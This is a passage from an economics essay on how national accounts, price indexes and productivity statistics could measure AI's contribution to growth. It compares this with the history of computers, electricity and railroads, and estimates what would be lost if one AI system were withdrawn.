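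Such a change in the rules can by itself alter measured growth. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA paper with experimental estimates, finds that counting data that organizations produce for their own use as an asset raises measured annual U.S. economic growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points. A companion study, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, finds that the change raises information technology's contribution to growth by about a third.

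Countries will adopt the new rules over several years. Coyle called the revision "very incremental" in the Technology Policy Institute interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*. The American accounts currently have no separate line for AI, according to BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*. Even a complete line for AI software would leave out most of the law firm's subscription, which is a purchased input, and all of its extra cases.

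### Why imported chips are subtracted

Statisticians also calculate GDP by adding up what final buyers spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a cloud company builds a data center for $100 million, including $70 million of imported servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million. GDP therefore rises by $30 million, the part produced at home. Imports are subtracted to remove the foreign production included in investment, not because they reduce GDP themselves.

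This correction is large for AI. American companies such as NVIDIA design most AI chips, but manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea make many of them. American cloud companies also import many of the finished servers from Mexico and Vietnam. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy compare several estimates of how much technology spending contributed to American growth in 2025.

| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of growth |
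|---|---|---|
| Investment in information-processing equipment and software, as a share of growth in demand (Jason Furman) | first half of 2025 | 92% |
| AI investment before subtracting imports (Evercore ISI) | first half of 2025 | 70% |
| Value added in technology industries (Carpinelli and colleagues) | first half of 2025 | 40% |
| Technology investment after subtracting imports (Carpinelli and colleagues) | first nine months of 2025 | about 20% |

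The 40% figure is higher than the 20% figure partly because it includes services that technology companies sold, as well as the equipment they installed. It also covers a lot of ordinary computing. The 20% may be slightly too high, because the investment includes office computers and other equipment unrelated to AI, or slightly too low, because the accounts may miss some of the profit that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

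Soto and colleagues try to narrow the estimate by combining software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. They have to estimate how imported computers were split between business investment and consumers, because the published tables don't separate the two. Their result varies considerably from quarter to quarter. When imports rose sharply, much of the apparent boost from investment disappeared.

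### Services that improve while getting cheaper

Growth figures also depend on how statisticians compare this year's AI service with last year's much weaker one. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tracked the lowest price of a model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Prices there are per token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word fragment. At a fixed level of performance, a token became about 35 times cheaper each year, but models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer. The price of an answer in one year, as a fraction of the year before, was therefore

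(1/35) × 2.2 ≈ 0.06

This is a fall of about 94%, whereas a fall of 20% to 30% a year is unusually fast in official statistics for technology such as computer chips. By this index, a law firm that spent $1 million on AI in each year would get about 16 times as much in the second. American spending on AI computing also grew by 142% in 2025, so the quantity of output from running models grew about 39-fold.

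Korinek and McKelvey use these prices to calculate an "AI GDP". They treat the AI sector as an island that sells AI services, invests in new models, and buys electricity and labor from the rest of the economy. Using rough assumptions, including an equal split of computing between training and running models, they estimate the island's GDP at $250 billion in 2025, about the revenue of American passenger airlines. At 2023 prices, the same output would be worth $31 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy.

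Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. A law firm that gets 16 times as much AI for its money doesn't finish 16 times as many cases, because lawyers still have to check the work and courts still have to hear the cases. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate, as an upper bound, that the improvement would have added 4 percentage points to American growth in 2025 if all of it had passed into final output.

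When businesses are the customers, even a perfect price index for AI would barely change GDP. If a law firm buys AI from a developer, the index would raise the measured quantity of AI sold and bought by the same amount, so the developer's inflation-adjusted value added would rise and the law firm's would fall. Any larger increase in measured GDP would have to come from a better measure of legal services. A household's chatbot subscription is final consumption, so the AI price index affects GDP directly.

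Nobody knows how AI sales divide between businesses and final users. Korinek and McKelvey write that most AI production counts as an input for other businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues, writing in January 2026, assume that a large share goes directly to final users, because other industries were still at an early stage of adopting AI. Their assumption has become less convincing as business use has grown, but to settle the question, statistical agencies would need to ask companies which AI services they buy.

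Official measures of software prices have been rising. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), suggests that added AI features may be part of the reason. If a subscription's price rises from $30 to $40 because it now includes an AI assistant, and statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, the assistant adds nothing to measured output.

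### Free use

GDP mostly counts things people pay for. Coyle and Poquiz estimated that in 2025 about 3% of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users were paying subscribers. The other 97% paid nothing for it, so statisticians had no purchase to record as household consumption.

Providing the free service doesn't add to GDP either. If the developer pays a cloud company $1 million to answer free users' questions, the cloud company's sales rise by $1 million, but the developer's costs, which are subtracted from its own sales, rise by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. National accounts also record almost nothing when a law firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, apart from the firm's electricity bill and any change in its legal services.

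Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Economists can estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month. Coyle and Poquiz list this method and two others, which use the cost of providing the service or the price of a paid version. Suppose a free chatbot costs $2 a month to run, its paid version costs $20, and a user would want $50 to give up the free one. Depending on the method, the same use is worth $2, $20 or $50, and only the last figure measures consumer surplus.

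Korinek and McKelvey expect consumer surplus from AI to be much larger than recorded revenue, as it is for many digital services. Even a precise estimate of that surplus would be hard to use in a trigger based on output, because it would measure how much people value the service. Someone who uses it for company or entertainment could value it highly and produce nothing with it.

### A third of growth, or 65%

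In August 2026, news outlets reported that AI was behind about a third of American economic growth. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes the figure to the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal described three ways AI was supporting the economy: technology companies' spending on computing, the construction of data centers, and a rise in AI-related share prices that made households richer and more willing to spend. The third includes, for example, a restaurant meal bought by someone whose shares have risen, even if no AI system helped produce the meal. Goldman Sachs estimated this wealth effect at 0.25% of GDP over the past year (Lichtenberg, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026).

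The investment company Apollo published a much higher figure in November. Its *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to growth over three quarters, when the economy grew by roughly 2% in total. Software and computers accounted for most of this. The figure counts spending on AI investment, and if it still includes imported equipment, subtracting those imports would lower it considerably.

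AI spending's share of growth also depends on how much the rest of the economy grows. In Apollo's calculation, everything else added about 0.7 percentage points to growth. If everything else had added 2.7 points, the same AI spending would have accounted for a third of growth instead of 65%.

Both figures measure AI's contribution to growth as one part of a sum. They are also easy to misread as the growth that would have been lost without AI, which can't be worked out without estimating what would have happened instead. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, objected in the August reports that "you can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged". Without the data centers, some of the builders, land and money would have gone to other projects.

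A few weeks before the 65% figure appeared, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg reports that Slok found flat revenue per worker and profit margins outside the seven largest technology companies, and saw no lift from AI in productivity growth. The two notes are consistent because the 65% figure measures spending on building AI, while the earlier note is about gains from using it.

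In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues also document a sharp rise in data-center investment and rapid adoption of AI, but judge AI's effects on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in American productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The investment boom is not evidence that using AI has already produced gains, though gains may still come, since productivity statistics tend to show the effects of a new technology late.

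Building a data center adds to GDP, even if nobody ever switches it on. The difference between building it and using it becomes clearer over several years. This hypothetical example assumes that all the equipment is made domestically and keeps working.

| Year | Spending on data centers | Change from the year before | Total built so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | | $100 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | +$100 billion | $300 billion |
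| 3 | $200 billion | none | $500 billion |
| 4 | $150 billion | −$50 billion | $650 billion |

Growth is the change in GDP, so data-center spending adds to growth in year 2, adds nothing in year 3 and reduces it in year 4. Yet year 4 has the most computing available and probably the most AI use. A trigger based on AI's share of growth could therefore take effect in year 2 and switch off in year 4, when the economy depends on AI most. The economy may soon reach something like year 3. Goldman Sachs expects the AI boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, although AI investment is still rising.

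### One company and one system

A statistician with access to an AI developer's books could calculate the company's value added. For some purposes, value added is a better measure than revenue, because it is the same whether the developer reports its sales through cloud companies gross or net.

A developer's value added still depends heavily on how the accounts treat training. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and pays cloud companies $12 billion, of which $5 billion is for serving customers and $7 billion is for training new models. If all the computing counts as a purchased input, the developer's value added is −$2 billion. If the training counts as investment, the developer has also produced a $7 billion asset for itself, so its value added is $5 billion before adding its researchers' wages.

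Outsiders can rarely do this calculation. Statistical agencies publish totals for industries, not for individual companies. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic are privately held, while Google and Meta don't publish separate revenue and profit for their AI research units. The large cloud companies don't separate AI from their older services either. Investment figures also mix AI with other spending. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns a large delivery business.

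A regulator could order a developer to disclose the missing figures and keep separate accounts for each product. It would then have to divide the cost of training any model that several products share. Even if it did this well, the accounts would show only the income that the developer and its staff earned from the system. In the payment example, the developer's value added is $0.4 million whether the law firm finishes 250 more cases or its lawyers never open the software.

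## Can productivity statistics isolate one technology, and how late do they show it?

National accounts show what a law firm pays for an AI system, but not how many extra cases the firm finishes because of it. Economists look for such gains in productivity statistics, which compare an economy's output with the labor and equipment it uses. These statistics can show that output is growing faster than inputs, but not why. The gains from past technologies also took decades to appear in them.

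### Growth accounting and its remainder

The simplest measure is labor productivity, or output per hour of work. It rises when workers get more equipment, and also when they get better results from the equipment they already have. Economists separate the two with growth accounting. They start from a production function like the earlier one, with capital (K) in place of AI services:

Y = TFP × K^α × L^(1−α)

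Y is output and L is labor. TFP stands for total factor productivity, a multiplier that covers everything except the amounts of capital and labor. Zeytoon-Nejad takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and then looks at the change over time:

growth of Y = α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L + growth of TFP

Statisticians can measure output, capital and hours. They use capital's share of income for α, which is correct if markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. TFP growth is the output growth that capital and hours don't account for. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and capital receives 35% of income.

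| Source of growth | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.35 × 4 | 1.40 |
| Labor | 0.65 × 1 | 0.65 |
| TFP | 3 − 1.40 − 0.65 | 0.95 |
| **Output** | | **3.00** |

Labor productivity grew by about 2%, because output grew by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Of that, 1.05 points came from extra capital per hour, which economists call capital deepening, and 0.95 points from total factor productivity (TFP).

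Robert Solow (1957) applied this method to the United States in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. Output per hour had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and extra capital accounted for only an eighth of the increase. Solow called the other seven eighths "technical change", a term he used for any shift in the production function, including better education. Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large remainder a year earlier and called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

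Many things could raise a law firm's measured TFP by 5%, and the remainder would be the same whichever of them was responsible. The firm might have started using an AI system, or hired a manager who assigns cases better. It might have grown large enough to spread the cost of a research library over more cases. New clients might have filled hours when its lawyers used to be idle. Or the firm might have finished as many cases as before, while statisticians underestimated the rise in legal fees and so mistook part of its revenue growth for extra output.

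Total factor productivity (TFP) also leaves out part of AI's contribution to output. If a firm buys AI software for long-term use, growth accounting treats the software as capital and attributes a normal return to it. Only gains beyond that return count toward TFP.

In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) call TFP a "black box" and suggest treating AI as a separate input, "digital labor", alongside capital and human labor. Economists would then calculate AI's contribution to output growth by multiplying its share of income by the growth in its quantity. If AI services earned 1% of national income and their quantity grew by 50%, their contribution would be 0.5 percentage points. AI would then appear in the accounts, but its income share would again be what suppliers earn, and the growth in quantity would depend heavily on the price index. Any benefit to the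 law firm beyond what it paid would still be in the remainder.

### Objections to the method itself

Some economists reject growth accounting altogether. In the 1950s Joan Robinson, at Cambridge in England, asked what unit could be used to measure K, the capital stock. A data center and a delivery van have no common unit except money, and their prices depend partly on the rate of return to capital, which the theory behind growth accounting is supposed to explain. In the Cambridge capital debate that followed, Paul Samuelson conceded in 1966 that a lower interest rate doesn't always lead to more capital-intensive production, as the theory had assumed. The same production method can be the cheapest at both a low and a high interest rate, while another is cheaper in between.

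Anwar Shaikh (1974), in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra*, raised a different problem. Value added is by definition the sum of wages and profits, so its growth must equal

capital's share × (growth of K + growth of the profit rate) + labor's share × (growth of L + growth of wages)

Comparing this with the growth-accounting equation shows that TFP growth is just a weighted average of the growth in profit rates and wages. In the example, a constant profit rate and a rise of about 1.5% in hourly wages would give the same remainder of 0.95 points. Shaikh showed that a Cobb-Douglas function could fit even invented data, plotted to spell the word "HUMBUG", well. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie develop the argument in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* (2013) and conclude that a good fit is no evidence that such a function exists.

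Solow replied to Shaikh that growth accounting assumes the production function and was never meant to test it. Other defenders add that the link with wages is useful because it gives economists a second way to calculate the same number. On the first problem, statisticians have replaced the single K with many types of equipment, each weighted by its estimated rental cost. These replies are enough to defend growth accounting as careful bookkeeping, but they confirm that each input's credit comes from an assumption about its returns rather than an observation of what would happen without it.

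### How economists credited computers

The closest precedent for AI is the computer. In 1987 Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) recall that economists took about 13 more years to agree that computers had contributed significantly to growth.

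Two studies published in 2000 did much to bring about that agreement. Both tried to explain why American labor productivity had sped up in the late 1990s. They were *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, and *Raising the Speed Limit*, by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh. Robert Gordon dissented in the same year, in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?*

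| | Periods compared | Rise in yearly growth | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | about 1 point | about two thirds from using information technology and producing computers |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1990–95 and 1995–98 | about 1 point | about 0.5 from capital, much of it computers, and 0.6 from TFP, minus 0.1 for slower gains in workers' skills |
| Gordon | 1972–95 and 1995–99 | about 1.3 points | about 0.5 from the business cycle, most of the rest from making and using computers |

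Gordon agreed that computer makers had become far more productive, but he found no acceleration in TFP in the 88% of the economy outside durable-goods manufacturing. On this view, companies had bought a lot of computers and received an ordinary return on them, and part of the boom would disappear in the next recession.

Gordon was probably too pessimistic about the recession, since productivity kept growing fast until about 2004. According to Highfill and Samuels, the eventual consensus was that producing and investing in information technology accounted for over a quarter of American growth in this period, but that there was limited evidence of spillovers, meaning gains to users beyond the return on the equipment they bought.

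To estimate how much computers contributed to economic growth, economists multiplied computers' share of income by the growth in the stock of computers. If computers earned 2% of all income and the stock grew by 25% a year, they contributed 0.5 percentage points to annual output growth. Economists calculated the income share, rather than observing it, by assuming that a dollar of computers earned the same return as a dollar of other capital, after allowing for how fast computers lose value. A company's new computers would therefore add the same amount to the estimate whether the company used them well or left them unused.

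Even this required better statistics than existed in 1987. Highfill and Samuels list improvements including a 1996 change in how the accounts add up different products, the 1999 decision to count software as investment, and wider use of price indexes that adjust for quality. AI is harder to treat this way because it has no line of its own in the accounts, as computers did, and customers mostly rent it rather than buy it as a durable good.

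### Why the gains come late

Electricity took even longer. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how American factories adopted electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. A broken belt or shaft could stop many machines at once.

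At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then put up a light, single-story building and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked. The first central power stations had opened in the early 1880s, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

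Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt's 1769 patent. Early engines burned too much coal to be worthwhile for most uses.

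Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave a general explanation of the delay in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions by the industries that use it. The technology and those inventions make each other more valuable, so each side has a reason to wait for the other. A factory owner puts off redesigning the building until motors improve, while the motor maker puts off improving them until more factories want them.

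| Technology | Starting point | Large effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1830–1870 | 60 to 100 years |
| Electricity | first central power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers | first commercial microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | about 25 years |

The starting points are debatable, especially for computers, which existed long before 1971. But the delays have become shorter, and AI has the further advantage that companies can use it on computers and networks they already own. Carollo and colleagues think AI has all three features of a general-purpose technology. If so, a gap of several years between adoption and measured gains would be normal.

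### The productivity J-curve

The gains from a new technology can arrive late, and official statistics can also understate what companies produce while they prepare for it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this. To benefit from AI, a company has to train people and redesign how they work. That effort is an investment that will pay off later, but statisticians rarely count it as output.

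Suppose a law firm normally finishes 100 cases a year. For two years its lawyers spend a tenth of their time designing a new way to review documents. Once the new process is ready, the firm finishes four extra cases a year.

| Year | Cases | Value of the redesign work, in cases | Measured TFP | TFP with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
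| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 100 |

In years 2 and 3, statisticians see the same staff finishing fewer cases, so measured TFP drops. In year 4, they see more cases from the same staff and computers. But the firm is also using the new process it built earlier, which statisticians don't count as capital. If they counted it, inputs would have risen by 4% along with output. Measured TFP therefore dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. True TFP never changed in this example, so neither the fall in year 2 nor the rise in year 4 is evidence of a change in technology. A real improvement would also raise the last column.

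Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how large this error was for computers, using stock prices to infer how much unrecorded investment accompanied each dollar of recorded investment. When they counted the intangible capital related to hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. If the gap had built up evenly over 30 years, official TFP growth would have been about half a percentage point too low every year. That error is almost as large as the recent change in productivity that economists are trying to explain. The estimate depends on investors having valued the companies correctly.

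The J-curve is easy to misuse. An optimist can explain weak productivity as the early dip and strong productivity as the later gain, so no figure would count against AI. To test the J-curve, researchers need separate evidence on what companies do when they adopt a new technology.

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the U.S. Census Bureau to survey manufacturers and combined the answers with official records on tens of thousands of businesses. The technologies they studied included machine vision for quality control and software that predicts when equipment will fail. According to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

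McElheran and colleagues found that plants' total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. They also tried to isolate the causal effect by comparing plants whose adoption depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and estimated a loss of about 44% for these plants. They warn that this estimate does not apply to companies that were well prepared for AI. A loss that large is hard to take literally even for these plants, but the estimates were negative on average across a range of methods.

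Adopters also built up inventories of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. At older plants, about half of the TFP loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance targets. These plants really did produce less for a while, so the dip was not just a measurement error. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Among younger plants, each standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2021.

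The data can't show when the gains overtook the losses, because the survey didn't record the year of adoption and the performance records end in 2022. The data also predate the widespread use of chatbots and coding agents. Because these tools need no new machinery, a law firm might have a shorter dip than a car factory, though retraining and reorganization would still take time.

Plants without AI had about 40% higher labor productivity if they belonged to a company that used AI elsewhere. If that estimate is even roughly right, a company can install an AI system at one site and see much of the gain at another, which makes it harder to attribute output to that system.

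### Does the recent pickup come from AI?

American labor productivity has been growing faster since about 2022, but economists disagree about how much faster, mainly because they compare different periods. The table gives estimates from an Economic Innovation Group essay by the economist Chad Syverson (2026); *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck for the Washington think tank CSIS; and *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Federal Reserve.

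| | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 0.7 points |
| Luck | 1.3% (2013–19) | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.1 points |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2% (2010–19) | 2.5% (mid-2022 to mid-2025) | 1.3 points |

The best-known case for crediting AI comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the J-curve paper. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported that he estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and saw a "harvest phase" beginning. Much of his argument relied on a data revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter economic growth at 3.7%. Together, these figures suggested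 that output per worker had risen.

The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 of them raises output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent. That still matters because the dispute is over a rise of only 0.7 to 1.3 points. The Decoder points out that the data are noisy, that spending on data centers could explain the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

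Quarterly figures change even more. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter, as Newsroom America reported. By November the estimate for that quarter was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The 3.6% in that headline is the first estimate for the third quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, which is close to Syverson's recent average. A trigger set at 2% and applied to the second quarter would have stayed off in August and taken effect in November.

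Luck argues that the pickup has little to do with technology. During the pandemic, many companies kept more workers than they needed. If a company has 105 workers and enough work for 100, its output per worker rises 5% when the extra five leave. Luck finds that hours grew most slowly after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted neither the slower growth in hours nor faster productivity growth through 2024. Luck also cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure of TFP that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. It rose 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labor productivity rose about 2.5%.

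This is good evidence against a large AI effect before 2025. It is weaker evidence for the period since then, because Luck's industry data end in 2024 and AI use has grown quickly. Companies also eventually run out of surplus workers, so Luck's explanation becomes less convincing the longer fast growth continues.

Other studies compare industries that use a lot of AI with those that use little. Çakır Melek and Miller find that industries with more AI users tended to have faster productivity growth. But AI use explained less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry added to the national pickup in productivity growth. Manufacturing, for example, added more than the information industry despite using less AI. Syverson finds a positive relationship that could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, where productivity rose a lot with little AI, more than doubles it, but Syverson admits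 that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

Highfill and Samuels tested whether growth in the most AI-intensive industries changed relative to other industries after 2021. Their answer depended on the year they used to identify the AI-intensive group.

| AI-intensive group chosen by | Extra TFP growth per year | Extra labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in 2022 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
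| AI use in 2018 | 0.9 points, could be chance | 0.6 points, could be chance |

The two groups differ in only one sector, with education in the first and finance in the second. It is also hard to believe that AI caused the larger result. In 2022, 5.2% of companies said they used AI, and a rate of 7.1% was enough to put a sector in the top quarter. If AI users produced a fifth of a sector's output, their TFP would have had to grow more than 10 percentage points faster a year to raise the sector's TFP growth by 2.1 points. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and don't separate companies that make AI from companies that use it.

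In *Productivity Bite*, incprodmonitor argues that building data centers can also raise measured productivity, because it uses a lot of capital and relatively little labor. If 5 of every 100 hours move from work worth $100 an hour to work worth $200, average output per hour rises by 5%, even though nobody has become better at their job.

AI probably didn't start the pickup, because growth increased from mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while AI investment was still small. Syverson notes that people were also changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often at the time. AI may well be contributing now, but none of these studies can measure how much. Researchers at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest that an AI boom may already have begun and will "only become clear in retrospect".

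U.S. budget forecasts already rely on an uncertain estimate of AI's effect on productivity. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares these forecasts for Congress, added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time in February 2026. Luck estimates that federal borrowing would be up to $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the pickup in productivity turns out to be temporary.

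### How many years after the fact

Publication alone delays productivity statistics by up to a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labor productivity figures about five weeks after a quarter ends, but it did not publish *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* for 2025 until November 2026.

It takes much longer to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically varies by 1.2 points around its average. Averaging over n years reduces the noise to 1.2/√n. By a common rule of thumb, a rise of d points stands out once it is twice as large as the noise:

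n = (2 × 1.2 / d)²

| Rise in yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 12 |
| 1 point | 6 |
| 1.5 points | 3 |
| 5 points | less than 1 |

This is a simplification, because it treats the old average as known exactly and each year as independent. According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies raised yearly growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. If AI began to have an effect of that size in 2025, economists could confirm the acceleration between about 2028 and 2031. Confirming a smaller effect would take until well into the 2030s. The J-curve could cause a similar delay, since Syverson says official figures may understate productivity for more than a decade. A sudden jump of 5 points would be obvious within a year or so, but no general-purpose technology has produced one across a whole economy.

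Even then, economists would only know that growth had risen. To credit AI, they would have to rule out other causes, as they tried to do for computers, and their estimate would cover AI in general. The studies of computers never estimated what Windows or any one manufacturer's machines had contributed. Growth accounting combines similar equipment into one input. The Census Bureau surveys that Highfill and Samuels used asked companies whether they used AI, but not whose AI it was. In the 2022 data, about a quarter of companies didn't know whether they used it. If every law firm in the country switched to another AI supplier of equal quality, none of these statistics would change.

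## How much output is lost when one AI system is withdrawn?

Economists can ask how much output would be lost if one AI system disappeared and its users switched to the next-best option, even though productivity statistics can't be broken down by AI system. Economic historians have asked the same question about railroads since the 1960s. Researchers can study a few real withdrawals of AI systems, all of them short.

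### Railroads and the canals that might have replaced them

Most historians once thought that the American economy could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railroads. Robert Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by estimating what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same freight by water and wagon. He called the extra cost the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula:

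social saving = (unit cost without the invention − unit cost with it) × quantity used with it

If railroads carry a million tons at $8 a ton and the alternative costs $10, the social saving is $2 million.

The result depends heavily on the alternative. If the only alternative had been wagons, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals available, the saving on long-distance shipments of farm products, which Fogel calculated first, was only about 1%. He also used maps to plan 37 extra canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth building if there had been no railroads. He estimated that even without those canals, the saving on all freight was at most 4.7% of gross national product, a measure close to GDP. In a review of the book, the economic historian Lance Davis explains Fogel's conclusion to mean that without railroads, Americans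 would have reached their January 1890 income per person by the end of March that year.

Heavy use of a railroad line was a poor guide to its value. Albert Fishlow found that America's main lines before the Civil War carried much of the traffic but accounted for only 8% of the social saving. They mostly followed routes that already had good canals, while the most valuable lines replaced wagons.

Some critics thought Fogel's method gave too high a figure because it assumes people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. Fogel accepted this in 1979. If shipments had fallen in proportion to the rise in price, the saving on farm products would have been 28% smaller. But this correction supports his argument, since he wanted an upper limit on the saving.

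The more serious objection is that the figure is too low. Paul David argued that cheap transport also let other industries grow and cut their own costs, and that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the principle but notes that David named no such industries, and suggests the retailer Sears as an example. Its 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages, and its business would have been much harder to run by canal.

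Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) later used manufacturing census data to compare counties that gained more market access with counties that gained less. Hornbeck's *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (2025) estimates that GDP would have been 27% lower without railroads, or 24% lower if Fogel's extra canals had been built.

Their estimate is so much larger because they reject one of Fogel's assumptions. Fogel reasoned that the country could always have paid the extra shipping cost, so it could not have lost more than that. This is true only if firms already produce the right amount. Suppose a factory can't borrow enough to expand, and its last $100 of labor and materials produces goods worth $130. If higher shipping costs make the factory use $100 less of them, the country loses $130 of goods and frees up only $100 of inputs for use elsewhere. Fogel's estimate leaves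 out this $30 loss because it counts only the extra shipping cost.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result depends on how common such factories were, which is hard to measure. More than a century later, economists' estimates of what railroads added in 1890 still differ by a factor of almost six.

### Three figures for one AI system

Suppose people use an AI system to do work worth $10 billion a year. Without any AI, the same people would produce $6 billion. With the next-best AI system they would produce $9.5 billion, but switching to it would cost $0.2 billion.

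| What happens without the system | Output, $ billion | Loss, $ billion | Question the loss answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 0 | 10 | How much work involves this system? |
| The same people work without AI | 6 | 4 | How much does AI in general add to this work? |
| They switch to the next-best system | 9.5 − 0.2 = 9.3 | 0.7 | How much would they lose in the first year if only this system disappeared? |

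The $10 billion figure measures volume. It would be the system's contribution only if everyone stopped work when the system was withdrawn. The $4 billion figure resembles Fogel's comparison with wagons, and the $0.7 billion figure resembles his comparison with canals. Both are removal values, but they assume different replacements. The $0.7 billion figure falls to $0.5 billion in the second year because users pay the switching cost only once.

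A single system's contribution can be small even when AI's total contribution is large. Suppose three companies each have a system like this one, and each system handles $10 billion of work. Withdrawing any one of them reduces output by $0.7 billion, so the three separate losses total $2.1 billion. Withdrawing all three at once reduces output by $12 billion, because users have no rival system to turn to. Most of what AI adds doesn't depend on any particular system, so none of them would reach a threshold of $1 billion per system, even though the industry adds $12 billion.

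The $0.7 billion figure also assumes that the rival can serve all the new customers at once. If it has enough computing power for only half of the work, people go back to doing the other half without AI. Output is then $4.75 billion + $3 billion − $0.1 billion = $7.65 billion, and the loss is $2.35 billion. Such shortages are realistic. Anthropic gave subscribers access to Claude Fable 5 in stages at launch because it could not predict demand and had limited capacity.

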